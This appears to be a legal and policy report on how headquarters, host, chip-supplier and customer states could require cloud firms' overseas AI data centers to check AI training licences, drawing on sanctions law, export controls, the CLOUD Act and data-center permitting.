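# Who Can Make a Cloud Firm's Overseas Data Centers Enforce an AI Licence

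## Which states have a claim over an overseas AI data center

Companies train large AI models in data centers, which hold thousands of specialised chips called AI accelerators. Many of these companies rent the chips from cloud firms such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A cloud firm may have its headquarters in one country (the headquarters state) and its data center in another (the host state). The chips may depend on technology from a third country (the chip-supplier state), which attaches conditions to their use abroad, and the customer may come from a fourth. All four governments then have some connection to the work done on the chips, but some connections are stronger than others.

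The overlap would matter a great deal if governments began to license AI. An AI licence would be official permission, under an international agreement, to train or run a model above a set size or capability. Size is usually measured by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training. A licence-check duty would require the cloud operator to confirm that a customer holds a valid licence, refuse the work if not, and keep or report records.

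No international AI licence exists. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Another group of 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed an agreement in July to found a World AI Cooperation Organisation. China describes the organisation's purpose in general terms, as cooperation and global governance (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026).

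Researchers have proposed going further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty with two FLOP thresholds. An international authority would monitor training runs above the first, and further training of existing models would be illegal above the second. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a scheme closer to a licence, in which each government approves the largest training runs on its own territory in advance and an international agency harmonises and monitors the national systems.

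### Why the duty would fall on cloud operators

The case for using cloud firms as enforcers comes mainly from *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). The paper compares cloud firms to airlines, which check passengers' identities and deny boarding, and to banks, which must verify customers and stop illicit flows of money. The powers it proposes for cloud operators include checking whether an AI system has a licence and cutting off customers who lack one.

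Regulating operators is attractive partly because there are few of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, get almost all of their computing power from cloud firms. But Google develops models on its own machines, so it would be checking itself. Heim and colleagues therefore want the rules to cover internal use, so that a firm cannot escape them by not counting itself as a customer.

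An operator checking a licence needs to know who the customer is, whether the job is a large training run and how much computing it will use. Heim and colleagues think operators can probably determine all of this from information they already hold, such as billing records and basic data on how customers use the hardware. At present, an operator cannot confirm what data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. A licence that depends on the size of a run would therefore be much easier for a cloud firm to check than one that depends on what the model can do. A customer could still hide the size of a run by splitting it between two operators, and Heim and colleagues list robustness to evasion among the problems still to solve.

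They also make the scheme's success depend on many states adopting it, because AI work could otherwise move to places with looser oversight. A government that wants to prevent this will look for a way to bind the data centers its own firms run abroad.

### How a cloud firm is put together

A cloud firm is usually a group of companies. The ultimate parent owns the others directly or through holding companies. The group typically has a subsidiary in the host state, a separate company registered under local law that employs the technicians, signs the power contracts and holds the permits. The subsidiary may own the site or lease it from a data-center landlord. The customer's contract may be with another company in the group.

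A data center's funders, builders and hardware suppliers can come from still other countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 data-center projects outside the United States and found that 537 involved a foreign government or company in some role.

The management software, called the control plane, opens accounts, assigns chips to customers, starts and stops jobs, and sends the bills. The firm can run it from another country, so the people able to refuse a customer may work far from the chips. Some cloud firms now sell services that are separated from this arrangement. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, opened a "sovereign" cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026 and promised physical and logical separation from its other regions, according to S&P Global (2026). Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*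 notes that such offerings can increase domestic control over computing infrastructure. But Amazon still owns the business, and separation mostly affects which staff and software can carry out an order.

### Making rules, judging cases and enforcing

International lawyers divide a state's jurisdiction into three powers: to make rules (prescribe), to judge cases in its courts (adjudicate) and to compel obedience by physical or administrative means (enforce). A parliament that orders its cloud firms to check licences in all their data centers worldwide is using the first power. A court that hears a case against the parent company for failing to do so is using the second. Seizing the parent's bank account and sending officers to disconnect the machines are both enforcement, but they may take place in different countries.

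A state needs a recognised link to a data center to make rules about it. The clearest link is territory, which lets the host state regulate the building, the people in it and the work done on the machines. A second is nationality, which lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. Nationality is harder to apply to a cloud group, because a company ordinarily has the nationality of the state where it is registered. The headquarters state can therefore claim the parent as its national, but the subsidiary is on its face a national of the host state.

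A state may also claim jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has substantial effects on its territory. Richardson and colleagues treat effects as a branch of the territorial principle, following the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law, an influential American summary of the law. The difficulty for AI is that a sufficiently dangerous model could have effects almost anywhere, so nearly every government could invoke this ground. The narrower protective principle covers foreign conduct that threatens a state's security or basic functions. The textbook cases are espionage and counterfeiting the state's currency. A government could argue that an unlicensed training run is a similar kind of threat, but this would extend the principle.

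None of these grounds fits the chip-supplier state well, because a chip has no nationality. The United States still asserts control over many foreign-made chips through its foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to certain goods because US technology, software or equipment was used to make them.

International law has no general ranking of these grounds for jurisdiction. Several states can be entitled to regulate the same training run, and their requirements may conflict.

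Enforcement is more exclusive, and the classic authority is the Lotus case. In August 1926 the French steamer Lotus collided with a Turkish ship, the Boz-Kourt, on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch, and France objected. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, ruled for Turkey, with the court's president casting the deciding vote.

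The court held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless some rule permits it. Turkey had not broken this rule, because it arrested and tried the officer on its own territory. The judges also thought a state had wide discretion to apply its laws and courts to events elsewhere, unless a rule forbade it. A 1958 treaty has since reversed the result for collisions at sea, and many lawyers now expect a state to show a recognised link before it regulates conduct abroad. But the ban on enforcing in another state's territory remains a basic rule.

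The headquarters state cannot send inspectors into an overseas data center, or cut its power, without the host state's consent. But it can fine the parent company at home, prosecute its directors or seize its assets, and leave the parent to instruct the subsidiary. The control plane makes this much more effective than it was for older industries. If that software runs from the headquarters state, an engineer there can block a job in the overseas data center within minutes, without any official crossing a border. It is debatable whether the headquarters state has then exercised power in the host state's territory. The engineer is a private employee obeying the law of the place where he works, but the host government may still object to machines on its soil going idle on a foreign order.

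*Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) draws on research into undersea cables to describe a similar shift from control by location to control by ownership. The first fibre-optic cables had many owners but converged on a few landing points, such as Miami and Porthcurno in Cornwall, which gave the US and British governments territorial control over the traffic. Newer cables land in more places and belong to a handful of very large cloud firms, so control passes to the states where those firms are based. The paper cites the US Cloud Act of 2018, which can oblige American companies to hand over data wherever they store it, and China's National Intelligence Law, which observers think has comparable effects. These laws are a useful but inexact precedent for a licence-check duty, because handing over a copy of data leaves the customer's service running,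 whereas a licence check may require the firm to turn the customer away.

### Where the accelerators are and who runs them

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) examined how these claims overlap by asking how much AI computing power is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centers, and which country's companies supply the accelerators. They studied nine public cloud providers that together hold about 70% of the global market. Three are American (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), three are Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and three are European (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud). The researchers counted cloud regions, which are clusters of large interconnected data centers, and used the providers' customer websites to find out which regions offer accelerators.

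ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of 225 cloud regions, 132 of which have accelerators. Those 132 are in 33 countries. Of these countries, 24 have chips suitable for training, and the other nine have only chips suited to inference (running a finished model). The United States hosts 26 of the 132 regions, China 22 and EU countries 27. But American companies run 87 of them, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*, which puts the number of countries at 32.

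Together, the two counts show roughly how many AI regions foreign firms run. Even if American firms ran every AI region in the United States, 61 of their 87 would still be abroad, which is more than half of all AI regions outside the country. By the same arithmetic, Chinese firms run at least 17 outside China. Since European firms run only six regions worldwide, foreign firms must run at least 21 of the 27 in the EU.

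The answer to the third question is lopsided, because Nvidia, an American company, supplies most of the accelerators and Taiwan makes the great majority of them. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, an infographic based on the Oxford work, puts the US chipmakers' share above 95%. Richardson and colleagues found US-designed chips in every AI project for which they had chip information.

OECD's *The geography of AI compute* explains that this census method records whether a type of chip is available at a location, not how many there are. This matters for licensing because a region with a few hundred accelerators counts the same as one with a hundred thousand, though only the second could host the largest training runs. The census also covers only nine providers, which leaves out some important suppliers. Epoch AI names Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main sources of computing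 power, and only Microsoft is in the census.

Richardson and colleagues measure size more closely by weighting each project by its reported investment. In their data, which end in the third quarter of 2024, US companies operated 18% of the projects outside the United States but 48% of the value, and 56% of the value of projects described as being for AI. Chinese companies operated 5% of the total value, which is probably an underestimate because China publishes little. They then take an outside estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, add 48% of the remaining 46%, and conclude that the US government could have a legal claim over roughly 76% of the total.

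The 76% figure is rough, by its source's own account. The data include planned projects, and 36% of the investment had no identified operator. The figure also measures only possible claims. It assigns a data center to the United States if the operator is American, regardless of any subsidiary in between, but a claim gives a state control only if the company cooperates or someone can force it to.

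More recent ownership figures are similar. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google alone held about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, and all Chinese companies together held just over 5%. The estimate excludes smuggled chips and any foreign capacity that Chinese firms rent. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposal for an EU regulation, says three non-EU firms hold over 70% of the European cloud market. It also objects that large providers are subject to foreign laws with extraterritorial effect, which apply to conduct outside the territory of the state that made them.

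Cloud data centers are spreading to more places. Bahrain, Israel, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had 16 cloud regions in total in early 2026, up from seven in 2021, according to S&P Global, though some of these may not contain AI chips. Host states also have some choice about whose firms they let in. In a census from October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues found that countries with a history of conflict with the United States or China were much less likely to host that country's cloud firms, even after allowing for trade. They interpreted this as a sign that host governments choose strategically. When a government chooses a cloud firm, it also chooses which headquarters state will have a claim over the firm's data centers on its territory.

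### Four states and one training run

Suppose a cloud firm's ultimate parent is in state A. Its subsidiary, registered in state B, runs a data center there in a leased building, and engineers in A operate the management software. The accelerators contain technology from state C, which allowed their export subject to conditions. A customer whose parent is in state D asks to reserve most of the site for several months, for a training run large enough to need an AI licence.

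| State | Link to the training run | Likely ground | What it might demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (headquarters) | The ultimate parent and the engineers who run the software | Nationality of the parent; territory, for staff and software in A | That the parent make all its subsidiaries check licences, refuse this run if there is none, and send the records to A's regulator |
| B (host) | The building, the local staff and the subsidiary | Territory; nationality of the subsidiary | That the subsidiary follow B's own licensing rules, keep customer records in B, or serve the customer whatever A has ordered |
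| C (chip supplier) | Technology in the accelerators | Disputed; conditions on the export, perhaps the protective principle | That only approved customers use the chips, and that the operator report who they are or lose future supplies |
| D (customer's home) | The customer's parent | Nationality of that parent; effects in D | That the customer obtain D's permission first, that other states accept a licence D has issued, or that the operator keep the customer's model secret from A |

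Some of these demands are compatible. The operator could check a licence for A and also report the customer's name to C, provided B lets the records leave the country. Others conflict, as when A orders the parent company to make its subsidiary refuse the run and B orders the subsidiary to carry it out. B may also have a blocking statute, which penalises firms for obeying specified foreign laws.

The international agreement behind the licence would not remove the problem by itself, because a treaty binds only the states that join it. If A and C are members and B and D are not, the customer may hold a permit from D that A does not recognise, for a run that is legal in B. The parent would then tell the subsidiary's manager in B to refuse the job, while B's law would require the manager to accept it.

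## How a headquarters state can bind a firm's foreign data centers

In the example of the unlicensed run, state A wants a subsidiary in state B to turn a customer away. A's parliament can put the duty on the parent company and rely on it to control the subsidiary. It can also require the subsidiary itself to obey A's law, or forbid A's citizens to take part in unlicensed work wherever they live. Governments have tried all three approaches in sanctions and export controls, though most of the evidence comes from the United States.

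### Orders to the parent company

An order to the parent is the easiest to justify, because the parent is a national of the headquarters state. The law would require the parent to adopt a group-wide licence-check policy, make its subsidiaries follow it and report any failures. If a subsidiary took on an unlicensed run, the regulator would fine the parent.

The European Union has had such a rule since June 2024, when its Russia sanctions began requiring EU companies to use their "best efforts" to ensure that the foreign companies they own or control do not undermine the sanctions. A parent has to do only what is feasible for it, and the regulation's preamble states that a foreign law may leave a parent unable to control a company it owns.

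A parent company might try to escape such a duty by staying out of the decision. Under US sanctions on Iran, a US company commits an offence if it changes its procedures so that a foreign affiliate can accept a particular Iranian contract without the approval it previously needed (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013). Without a similar clause in a licensing law, a cloud firm could avoid the duty by handing all decisions about large training runs to its local managers.

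The order also has to pass from the parent to the subsidiary's staff. The parent uses its shares to choose the subsidiary's directors, the directors appoint managers, and the managers instruct the staff. Host-state company law governs each step, so a host-state court can block any of them.

In *Fruehauf v. Massardy*, a French court let a French subsidiary go ahead with a sale that the US government had ordered its American parent to stop. In December 1964 the trailer maker Fruehauf-France agreed to supply the French truck manufacturer Berliet with trailers worth about 1.8 million francs, which Berliet meant to sell to China. Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit owned two-thirds of Fruehauf-France. The US Treasury, which enforced an embargo on China, ordered the parent to stop the deal. Berliet would not release Fruehauf-France from its contract and threatened to claim damages. The French directors,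 a minority on the board, went to court, and the court put a temporary administrator in charge of Fruehauf-France for three months so that it could deliver the trailers.

The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment in May 1965. It reasoned that cancelling the contract would ruin the company's finances and put more than 600 people out of work, and that the company's interests came before those of its majority shareholder. The US Treasury then accepted that the parent had lost control and did not punish it.

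A host state would find it harder to rescue a cloud subsidiary in this way. The administrator at Fruehauf-France had a factory with the workers and parts to build trailers. An administrator at a data center would have the building and the chips, but if the parent ran the control plane from its home country, he might not have the passwords or software to assign those chips to a customer. The host state could then control the data center but be unable to use it until local engineers had replaced the software.

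### Rules that cover the subsidiary itself

Most US sanctions bind "US persons". The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers them, usually excludes foreign subsidiaries from this term. OFAC's *Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations* (2022) define US persons as citizens, permanent residents, anyone in the United States, and entities organised under US law, including their foreign branches. A branch is part of the same legal company, so an American cloud firm that ran a data center abroad through a branch would have to obey the Russia sanctions there. A local subsidiary running the same data center would fall outside the definition.

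The Cuba sanctions are broader. Their definition of a *Person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), includes any organisation, "wherever organized or doing business", that US citizens, residents or companies own or control.

The Iran sanctions have a similar reach, but they keep the usual definition of a US person and add a separate ban for foreign entities. Under the amendment in the Federal Register (2012), a US person owns or controls a foreign entity if it holds at least 50% of the equity by vote or value, holds a majority of the board seats, or "otherwise controls the actions, policies, or personnel decisions of the entity". The entity breaks the rule if it makes a deal with Iran that a US person could not make, and knows or has reason to know that it is doing so. OFAC's *What is the prohibition on U.S.-owned or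 -controlled foreign entities* (2018) explains that the American owner faces the same civil penalties for the entity's violation as a US person would for the same conduct.

Few other programmes go this far. The *Tri-Seal Compliance Note* (2024), from the US Departments of Commerce, the Treasury and Justice, gives only one other example, a part of the North Korea sanctions that covers foreign companies owned or controlled by US financial institutions. According to the *OFAC Consolidated Note on 560.215 and 560.556*, the Iran programme is the only one under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most modern US sanctions, that applies most of its prohibitions to every US-owned or US-controlled foreign entity.

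US law can still bind a subsidiary outside the definition, because it also forbids foreigners to cause a US person to break sanctions. The Departments of Commerce, the Treasury and Justice give the example of Toll Holdings, an Australian freight company that paid about $6.1 million in 2022. Some of its shipments involved North Korea, Iran and Syria, and the related payments passed through American banks. A cloud subsidiary could be in a similar position if each job it accepted passed through software that its parent's staff ran in the United States.

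Applied to a licence-check duty, the Iran test would easily cover the wholly owned subsidiaries of large cloud firms, but joint ventures would be harder. Suppose an American firm held 40% of a data-center company in the Gulf, supplied its control plane and chose its senior engineers. The firm would fail the equity test. If it also failed the board-seat test, a regulator would have to prove that it "otherwise controls" the company.

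A subsidiary can also become subject to a rule like this without its managers knowing. Key Logistics Colombia had arranged freight since 2011. In December 2021 it was bought by Key Holding, a Delaware company, which made it subject to US sanctions on Cuba. Its managers did not know this, and between January 2022 and July 2023 the firm arranged 36 shipments to Cuba, mostly of food, worth about $3.1 million. Key Holding discovered the shipments in January 2024 while preparing for its own sale, and paid $608,825 to settle the matter (OFAC, 2025).

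In August 2018 Rice Lake, a Wisconsin company that makes weighing equipment, emailed the manager of Dini Argeo, its Italian subsidiary, to say that sales to Iran were now illegal. The email was in English and quoted the regulations without further explanation. Dini stopped selling directly to Iran but filled eight orders from a distributor in the United Arab Emirates, knowing that the goods would go on to Iran. OFAC (2026) found that Dini's staff did not seem to realise that indirect sales were also illegal, and that Rice Lake had not monitored the subsidiary. Rice Lake learned of the sales from a tip in late 2021 and later paid $60,764.

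A data center could make Dini's mistake if an unlicensed customer rented its chips through a reseller. But instead of relying on an email and a tip, a cloud parent could program the control plane to reject any reservation above a certain size until someone entered a valid licence number. It could also compare usage records across all its subsidiaries. Key Holding and Rice Lake both reported themselves, so their cases don't show how many subsidiaries break the rules undetected.

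A licensing law should not copy the Iran rule's divestment exception. The 2012 amendment let American owners avoid penalties if they sold the foreign entity or ended their business with it by February 2013. This made sense for sanctions, because a sale would separate the American owner from the Iranian trade. But if a cloud firm sold a data center to escape a duty to check licences, the chips would still be there, under an owner who might have no such duty.

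### Duties on citizens who work abroad

A state can also regulate its citizens directly. The Iran regulations in the eCFR bar US persons, "wherever located", from taking part in most trade with Iran, whoever employs them.

The penalties can be large. In February 2026, an American agreed to pay $3,777,000, about six times what Key Holding paid, for serving as an executive and board member of four Syrian real-estate companies between 2018 and 2021. The work OFAC (2026) describes was ordinary management, such as signing financial statements and approving expenses.

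Rules on individuals can also affect companies that have no American parent. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and permanent residents from supporting advanced chip production in China without permission. ASML, a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers there. A similar ban on unlicensed AI training would cover American engineers at a French or Emirati data center, whom neither an order to a US parent nor the owned-or-controlled test could reach.

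But an operator can replace the engineers or take them off the job. A ban on individuals would delay an unlicensed run only if the operator depended on skills it could not find elsewhere. It is also hard on the engineers, who may have to quit a job in one country to avoid prosecution in another.

### The presumption that US statutes stop at the border

American courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australians who had bought the bank's shares in Australia sued it in New York over an alleged fraud that began at the bank's mortgage company in Florida. The Supreme Court held that the main US law against securities fraud did not cover their purchases, because Congress had not mentioned foreign share deals and the judges refused to guess what it would have wanted.

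The court set out the test more fully in *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016). A judge first asks whether the statute gives a clear, affirmative indication that it applies abroad. If it does not, the judge identifies the statute's focus (the conduct it regulates or the interests it protects) and asks whether the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States.

The European Community and 26 of its member states had sued the tobacco company under RICO, the US racketeering law, accusing it of joining a global money-laundering scheme. The court found that RICO's prohibitions apply to some foreign conduct because they incorporate other crimes that Congress had expressly extended abroad. It found no sign that Congress had also extended the section that lets private victims sue, so those victims must show an injury inside the United States. Because the court examined the sections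 separately, Congress would need clear wording both for a licence-check duty and for the means of enforcing it.

Employment law offers a model. In *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Co.* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the federal ban on job discrimination did not protect an American who worked in Saudi Arabia. Later that year, Congress extended the statute to US citizens working abroad. If an American employer controls a foreign company, the statute now presumes that the company's discrimination is the employer's own act. It lists the factors that establish control, such as common management and common ownership. It also excuses an employer when compliance would break the law of the country where the employee works.

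A licensing statute could follow the same plan. Congress would state that the duty applies to data centers outside the United States and define which foreign operators are under American control. It would treat an operator's failure to check a licence as its parent's failure and penalize the parent accordingly. Congress would also have to decide whether to excuse an operator whose host state requires it to serve the customer. Copying the discrimination law's exception would be risky, because a host state could defeat the licence check by passing a law against it.

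Alternatively, Congress could regulate only what firms do at home. A law might forbid American companies to use a control plane in the United States to assign chips to an unlicensed run. An engineer in Seattle who did this would be breaking the law in Seattle, even if the chips were in Jakarta, so the presumption would probably not matter. But a firm could avoid this law by moving the software and the engineer to another country.

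The presumption against extraterritoriality is a rule for reading American statutes, and Congress can override it even if other governments object. Those governments may still argue that applying the statute abroad breaks international law.

### Corporate nationality and the local subsidiary

The strongest argument against the headquarters state's authority is usually that the subsidiary is a local company. The leading authority is *Barcelona Traction*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1970. The company supplied electricity in Catalonia but was incorporated in Canada, and Belgium said that Belgians owned most of the shares. After a Spanish court declared the company bankrupt in 1948, Belgium brought a claim against Spain on the shareholders' behalf. The court rejected the claim by 15 votes to one, holding that the right to protect a company belongs to the state under whose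 laws it is incorporated and where it has its registered office, in this case Canada.

*Barcelona Traction* decided which state could bring a claim and did not directly concern the power to regulate. But lawyers commonly use the same test of nationality for both questions, so a headquarters state's control is weakest over local subsidiaries. If an American cloud firm's German subsidiary counts as German, the United States needs some other ground for regulating it, such as its parent's nationality or the effects of its work.

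American lawyers have long disagreed about how far a state can regulate foreign subsidiaries on the basis of their parent's nationality. The Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law (1987), the predecessor of the current American summary, takes a middle position. Under it, a state may not ordinarily regulate foreign companies because its nationals own them, but it may do so in exceptional cases. Relevant considerations include whether the regulation is essential to a major national programme that would fail if it left out foreign subsidiaries, and whether it conflicts with the law of the subsidiary's own state. The Restatement also treats an order to the subsidiary as harder to justify than an order to the parent.

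There would be a fair case for applying an AI licence abroad under this test, since developers could avoid a purely domestic rule by renting the same firm's chips in another country. The case would be much weaker if the host state had chosen to allow unlicensed runs.

The United States tried to regulate American firms' European subsidiaries on a large scale in 1982. After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan restricted American exports for a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas from Siberia to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the restrictions to foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled, and to foreign manufacturers using American technology under licence. Western European governments wanted the pipeline, and the European Community protested that the extension broke international law. France ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary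 of a Texas company, to deliver the promised compressors. When Dresser France complied in August, the US government cut the company off from American goods and technology.

Another subsidiary obeyed the United States and lost in court. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company in the Geosource group of Houston, had agreed to sell a French company 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, for use in the Soviet Union. It refused to deliver them because of the embargo, and in September 1982 a judge in The Hague ordered it to deliver or pay 10,000 guilders a day.

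The judge considered the possible grounds for American jurisdiction. Sensor's nationality did not provide one, because the company was incorporated under Dutch law with its registered office in the Netherlands, and a 1956 treaty between the two countries recognised companies on that basis. The protective principle did not cover this kind of foreign-policy measure. The judge also could not see how selling goods of non-American origin from the Netherlands to the Soviet Union would have direct and unlawful effects in the United States.

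Reagan lifted the restrictions in November 1982. The Dutch judgment was an urgent ruling by a lower court, so its authority is limited. A government defending an AI licence could also argue that a dangerous model would have much more direct effects on its people than a shipment of geophones. But it would face the same objection about nationality, and the subsidiary's manager, like Sensor's, would face a fine in the host country for refusing the customer or a penalty on the parent for serving them.

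### Microsoft's emails in Ireland and the CLOUD Act

After losing a case against Microsoft, the United States made the duty to hand over data under its data-access law depend on what the American company controls. This mostly avoids the question of the subsidiary's nationality.

In December 2013 a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for an email account in a drugs investigation. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States but refused to supply the emails, which were in a data center in Dublin. Its American staff could have retrieved them remotely. Two judges ruled against the company, but a federal appeals court reversed them in 2016. Following *Morrison*, it found no sign that Congress had meant warrants under the Stored Communications Act of 1986 to apply abroad. It thought the statute's focus was users' privacy, and that the invasion of privacy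 would take place in Ireland, where the emails were.

The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in February 2018. Congress passed the CLOUD Act the next month, before the Court had ruled, and the Court then dismissed the case as moot. The act requires a provider to preserve or disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. The appeals court had found no such clear statement in the older law. The act also allows agreements with other governments on access to data.

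American courts already used the phrase "possession, custody, or control" in civil lawsuits. A company generally has control of a document if it has a legal right to obtain it, and some courts also accept the practical ability to do so. A parent company usually meets either test for the records of a wholly owned subsidiary. The order therefore goes to the American parent, and the prosecutor does not have to show that an Irish subsidiary is American.

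Congress could write a duty to check licences in the same way, covering all the computing power in a US cloud firm's possession, custody or control, wherever it is. But a customer the firm refused might sue its subsidiary in the host state for breach of contract. It is also unclear how the control test would apply to "sovereign" clouds. If local staff held the only passwords, the parent would have no practical control but might keep a legal right to demand access.

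European governments are well aware of the CLOUD Act, and a subsidiary cannot promise them that its parent will disobey a valid order in its home country. In June 2025, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. The senators asked whether he could guarantee that data on French citizens would never go to the US government without the French authorities' agreement. He said he could not, and added that it had never happened.

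A white paper by the law firm CMS argues that the danger is smaller than this suggests, because US orders are subject to legal limits and relatively few cases have been publicly reported. CMS is arguing against the European Commission's proposed sovereignty levels for cloud services, the stricter of which depend on European ownership and control. But the paper also gives an example of a host state using the same power through a local subsidiary to reach data elsewhere in the group. A Canadian court ordered the Canadian subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French provider, to produce account data, although the company argued that the data was outside Canada and that the subsidiary could not access it.

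### The 2024 proposal on cloud customers

The United States came closer to a licence-check duty in January 2024. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces US export controls, proposed to make American cloud firms identify their foreign customers. The text in the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* would have required the firms to verify these customers' identities, keep records and make their foreign resellers do the same. Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers* explains that the American firm would have been responsible for its resellers' compliance and would have had to certify it to BIS every year. ("IaaS", infrastructure as a service, is the renting of computing power.)

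Firms and resellers would also have had to report any foreign customer's training run for a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. President Biden's October 2023 executive order, the basis for this requirement, used a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations. The customer would not have needed permission for the run. BIS could have ordered a firm to restrict or close accounts used by malicious foreign hackers, but otherwise the firm would only have had to know its customers and report them.

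The proposal had the same gap as the Russia sanctions. Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* notes that the proposal did not, on its face, apply to cloud providers outside the United States, and that its definition of a US person included foreign branches but not foreign subsidiaries. A subsidiary that resold its parent's service could perhaps have counted as a foreign reseller. A subsidiary that ran its own data center and sold the capacity in its own name would have been harder to cover.

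President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The customer checks rested instead on an older order, from January 2021, but no final rule seems to have followed.

Similar duties have survived in narrower forms. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has applied know-your-customer requirements country by country or case by case. Many of these requirements resemble conditions in the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 regulation on chip exports that the administration does not enforce. The location of a firm's headquarters has also become a test of trust. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that in November 2026 BIS began to require licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia,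 Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempted transactions with qualifying companies whose ultimate parent is American, subject to reporting. A licence-check duty on American parents would give that trust a firmer basis, since the location of a headquarters currently reveals little about who is using the chips.

### Headquarters control without the host's consent

Headquarters control would be relatively quick to set up. One American statute could cover about two-thirds of the AI regions in the Oxford census through a handful of parent companies. Those companies already have the customer records and usually the software to stop a job. They would also apply one standard everywhere, so a customer Amazon refused in Virginia could not rent the same chips from Amazon in Mumbai. Some host states have no agency able to assess a large training run, and their people would benefit from having the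 check done elsewhere.

The objection is that the host state has the strongest claim over the data center and has not agreed to let another state control it. The host state supplies the land and electricity, but its voters cannot remove the foreign officials who decide which customers may use the machines. Its government may also struggle to tell whether those officials refused a customer to protect the public from a dangerous model or to protect an American developer from a competitor. In 1982, close allies of the United States shared its opposition to martial law in Poland but still ordered companies to defy the US government.

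When host governments let in a foreign cloud firm, they give only weak consent to some foreign control. Lehdonvirta and colleagues found signs that governments choose these firms strategically. But a government that approved a data center in 2023 could not have considered a licensing law that did not exist, and it may have had no domestic firm able to build the center.

Host governments can also respond by buying from local firms, requiring control planes that the foreign parent cannot operate, or forbidding subsidiaries to comply. Each would reduce the headquarters state's power over time, and customers without licences would have the most reason to move to the new suppliers. A headquarters state that wanted to keep its power would therefore use it sparingly, for instance by ordering refusals only for the largest training runs and leaving smaller ones to the host. It would meet much less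 resistance in host states that had joined the licensing agreement, because the parent would be enforcing a rule the host had accepted.

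## What the host state controls: facilities, data and public contracts

The host state has a simpler legal position than the headquarters state, because the data center is on its territory. Its parliament can require the local subsidiary to check licences under ordinary domestic law, and its officials can enter the building without asking another government. It lacks full use of these powers only where it has agreed to limit them, as Luxembourg did when it agreed to host a "data embassy" of Estonian government servers. The harder problems are practical, since officials inside the data center may be unable to tell what the chips are doing, and a strict host may lose investment to a neighbour.

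### Permission to build, connect and operate

A government could attach the duty to the construction permit. Singapore paused new data centers in 2019. When it reopened applications in 2022, it chose among bidders partly on energy efficiency. Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, set up a committee in 2024 that turned down nearly 30% of applications in its first months to protect water and electricity supplies. A permit could also require a working licence-check system before the site opens. But a government grants a construction permit only once, and existing data centers already have theirs. If the government added conditions later, a foreign owner might claim compensation under an investment treaty.

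Governments can also offer faster permits in return for cooperation. Under the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, member states would designate "acceleration zones" with a 12-month limit on permit decisions, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would also give each zone a baseline permit covering the approvals data centers commonly need, apart from the grid connection. A similar law could reserve these advantages for operators that check AI licences, though an operator could decline and build outside the zone.

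Electricity gives the host state more lasting control over the site. Since 2021, Ireland's energy regulator has told grid companies to judge data-center applications by where the site is and whether it can generate its own power. Such a regulator usually has authority only over energy, so parliament would have to extend its powers before it could refuse a connection over AI licences. Disconnecting a working site would also be crude, because it would cut off every customer, including any hospital or bank that had nothing to do with the unlicensed run.

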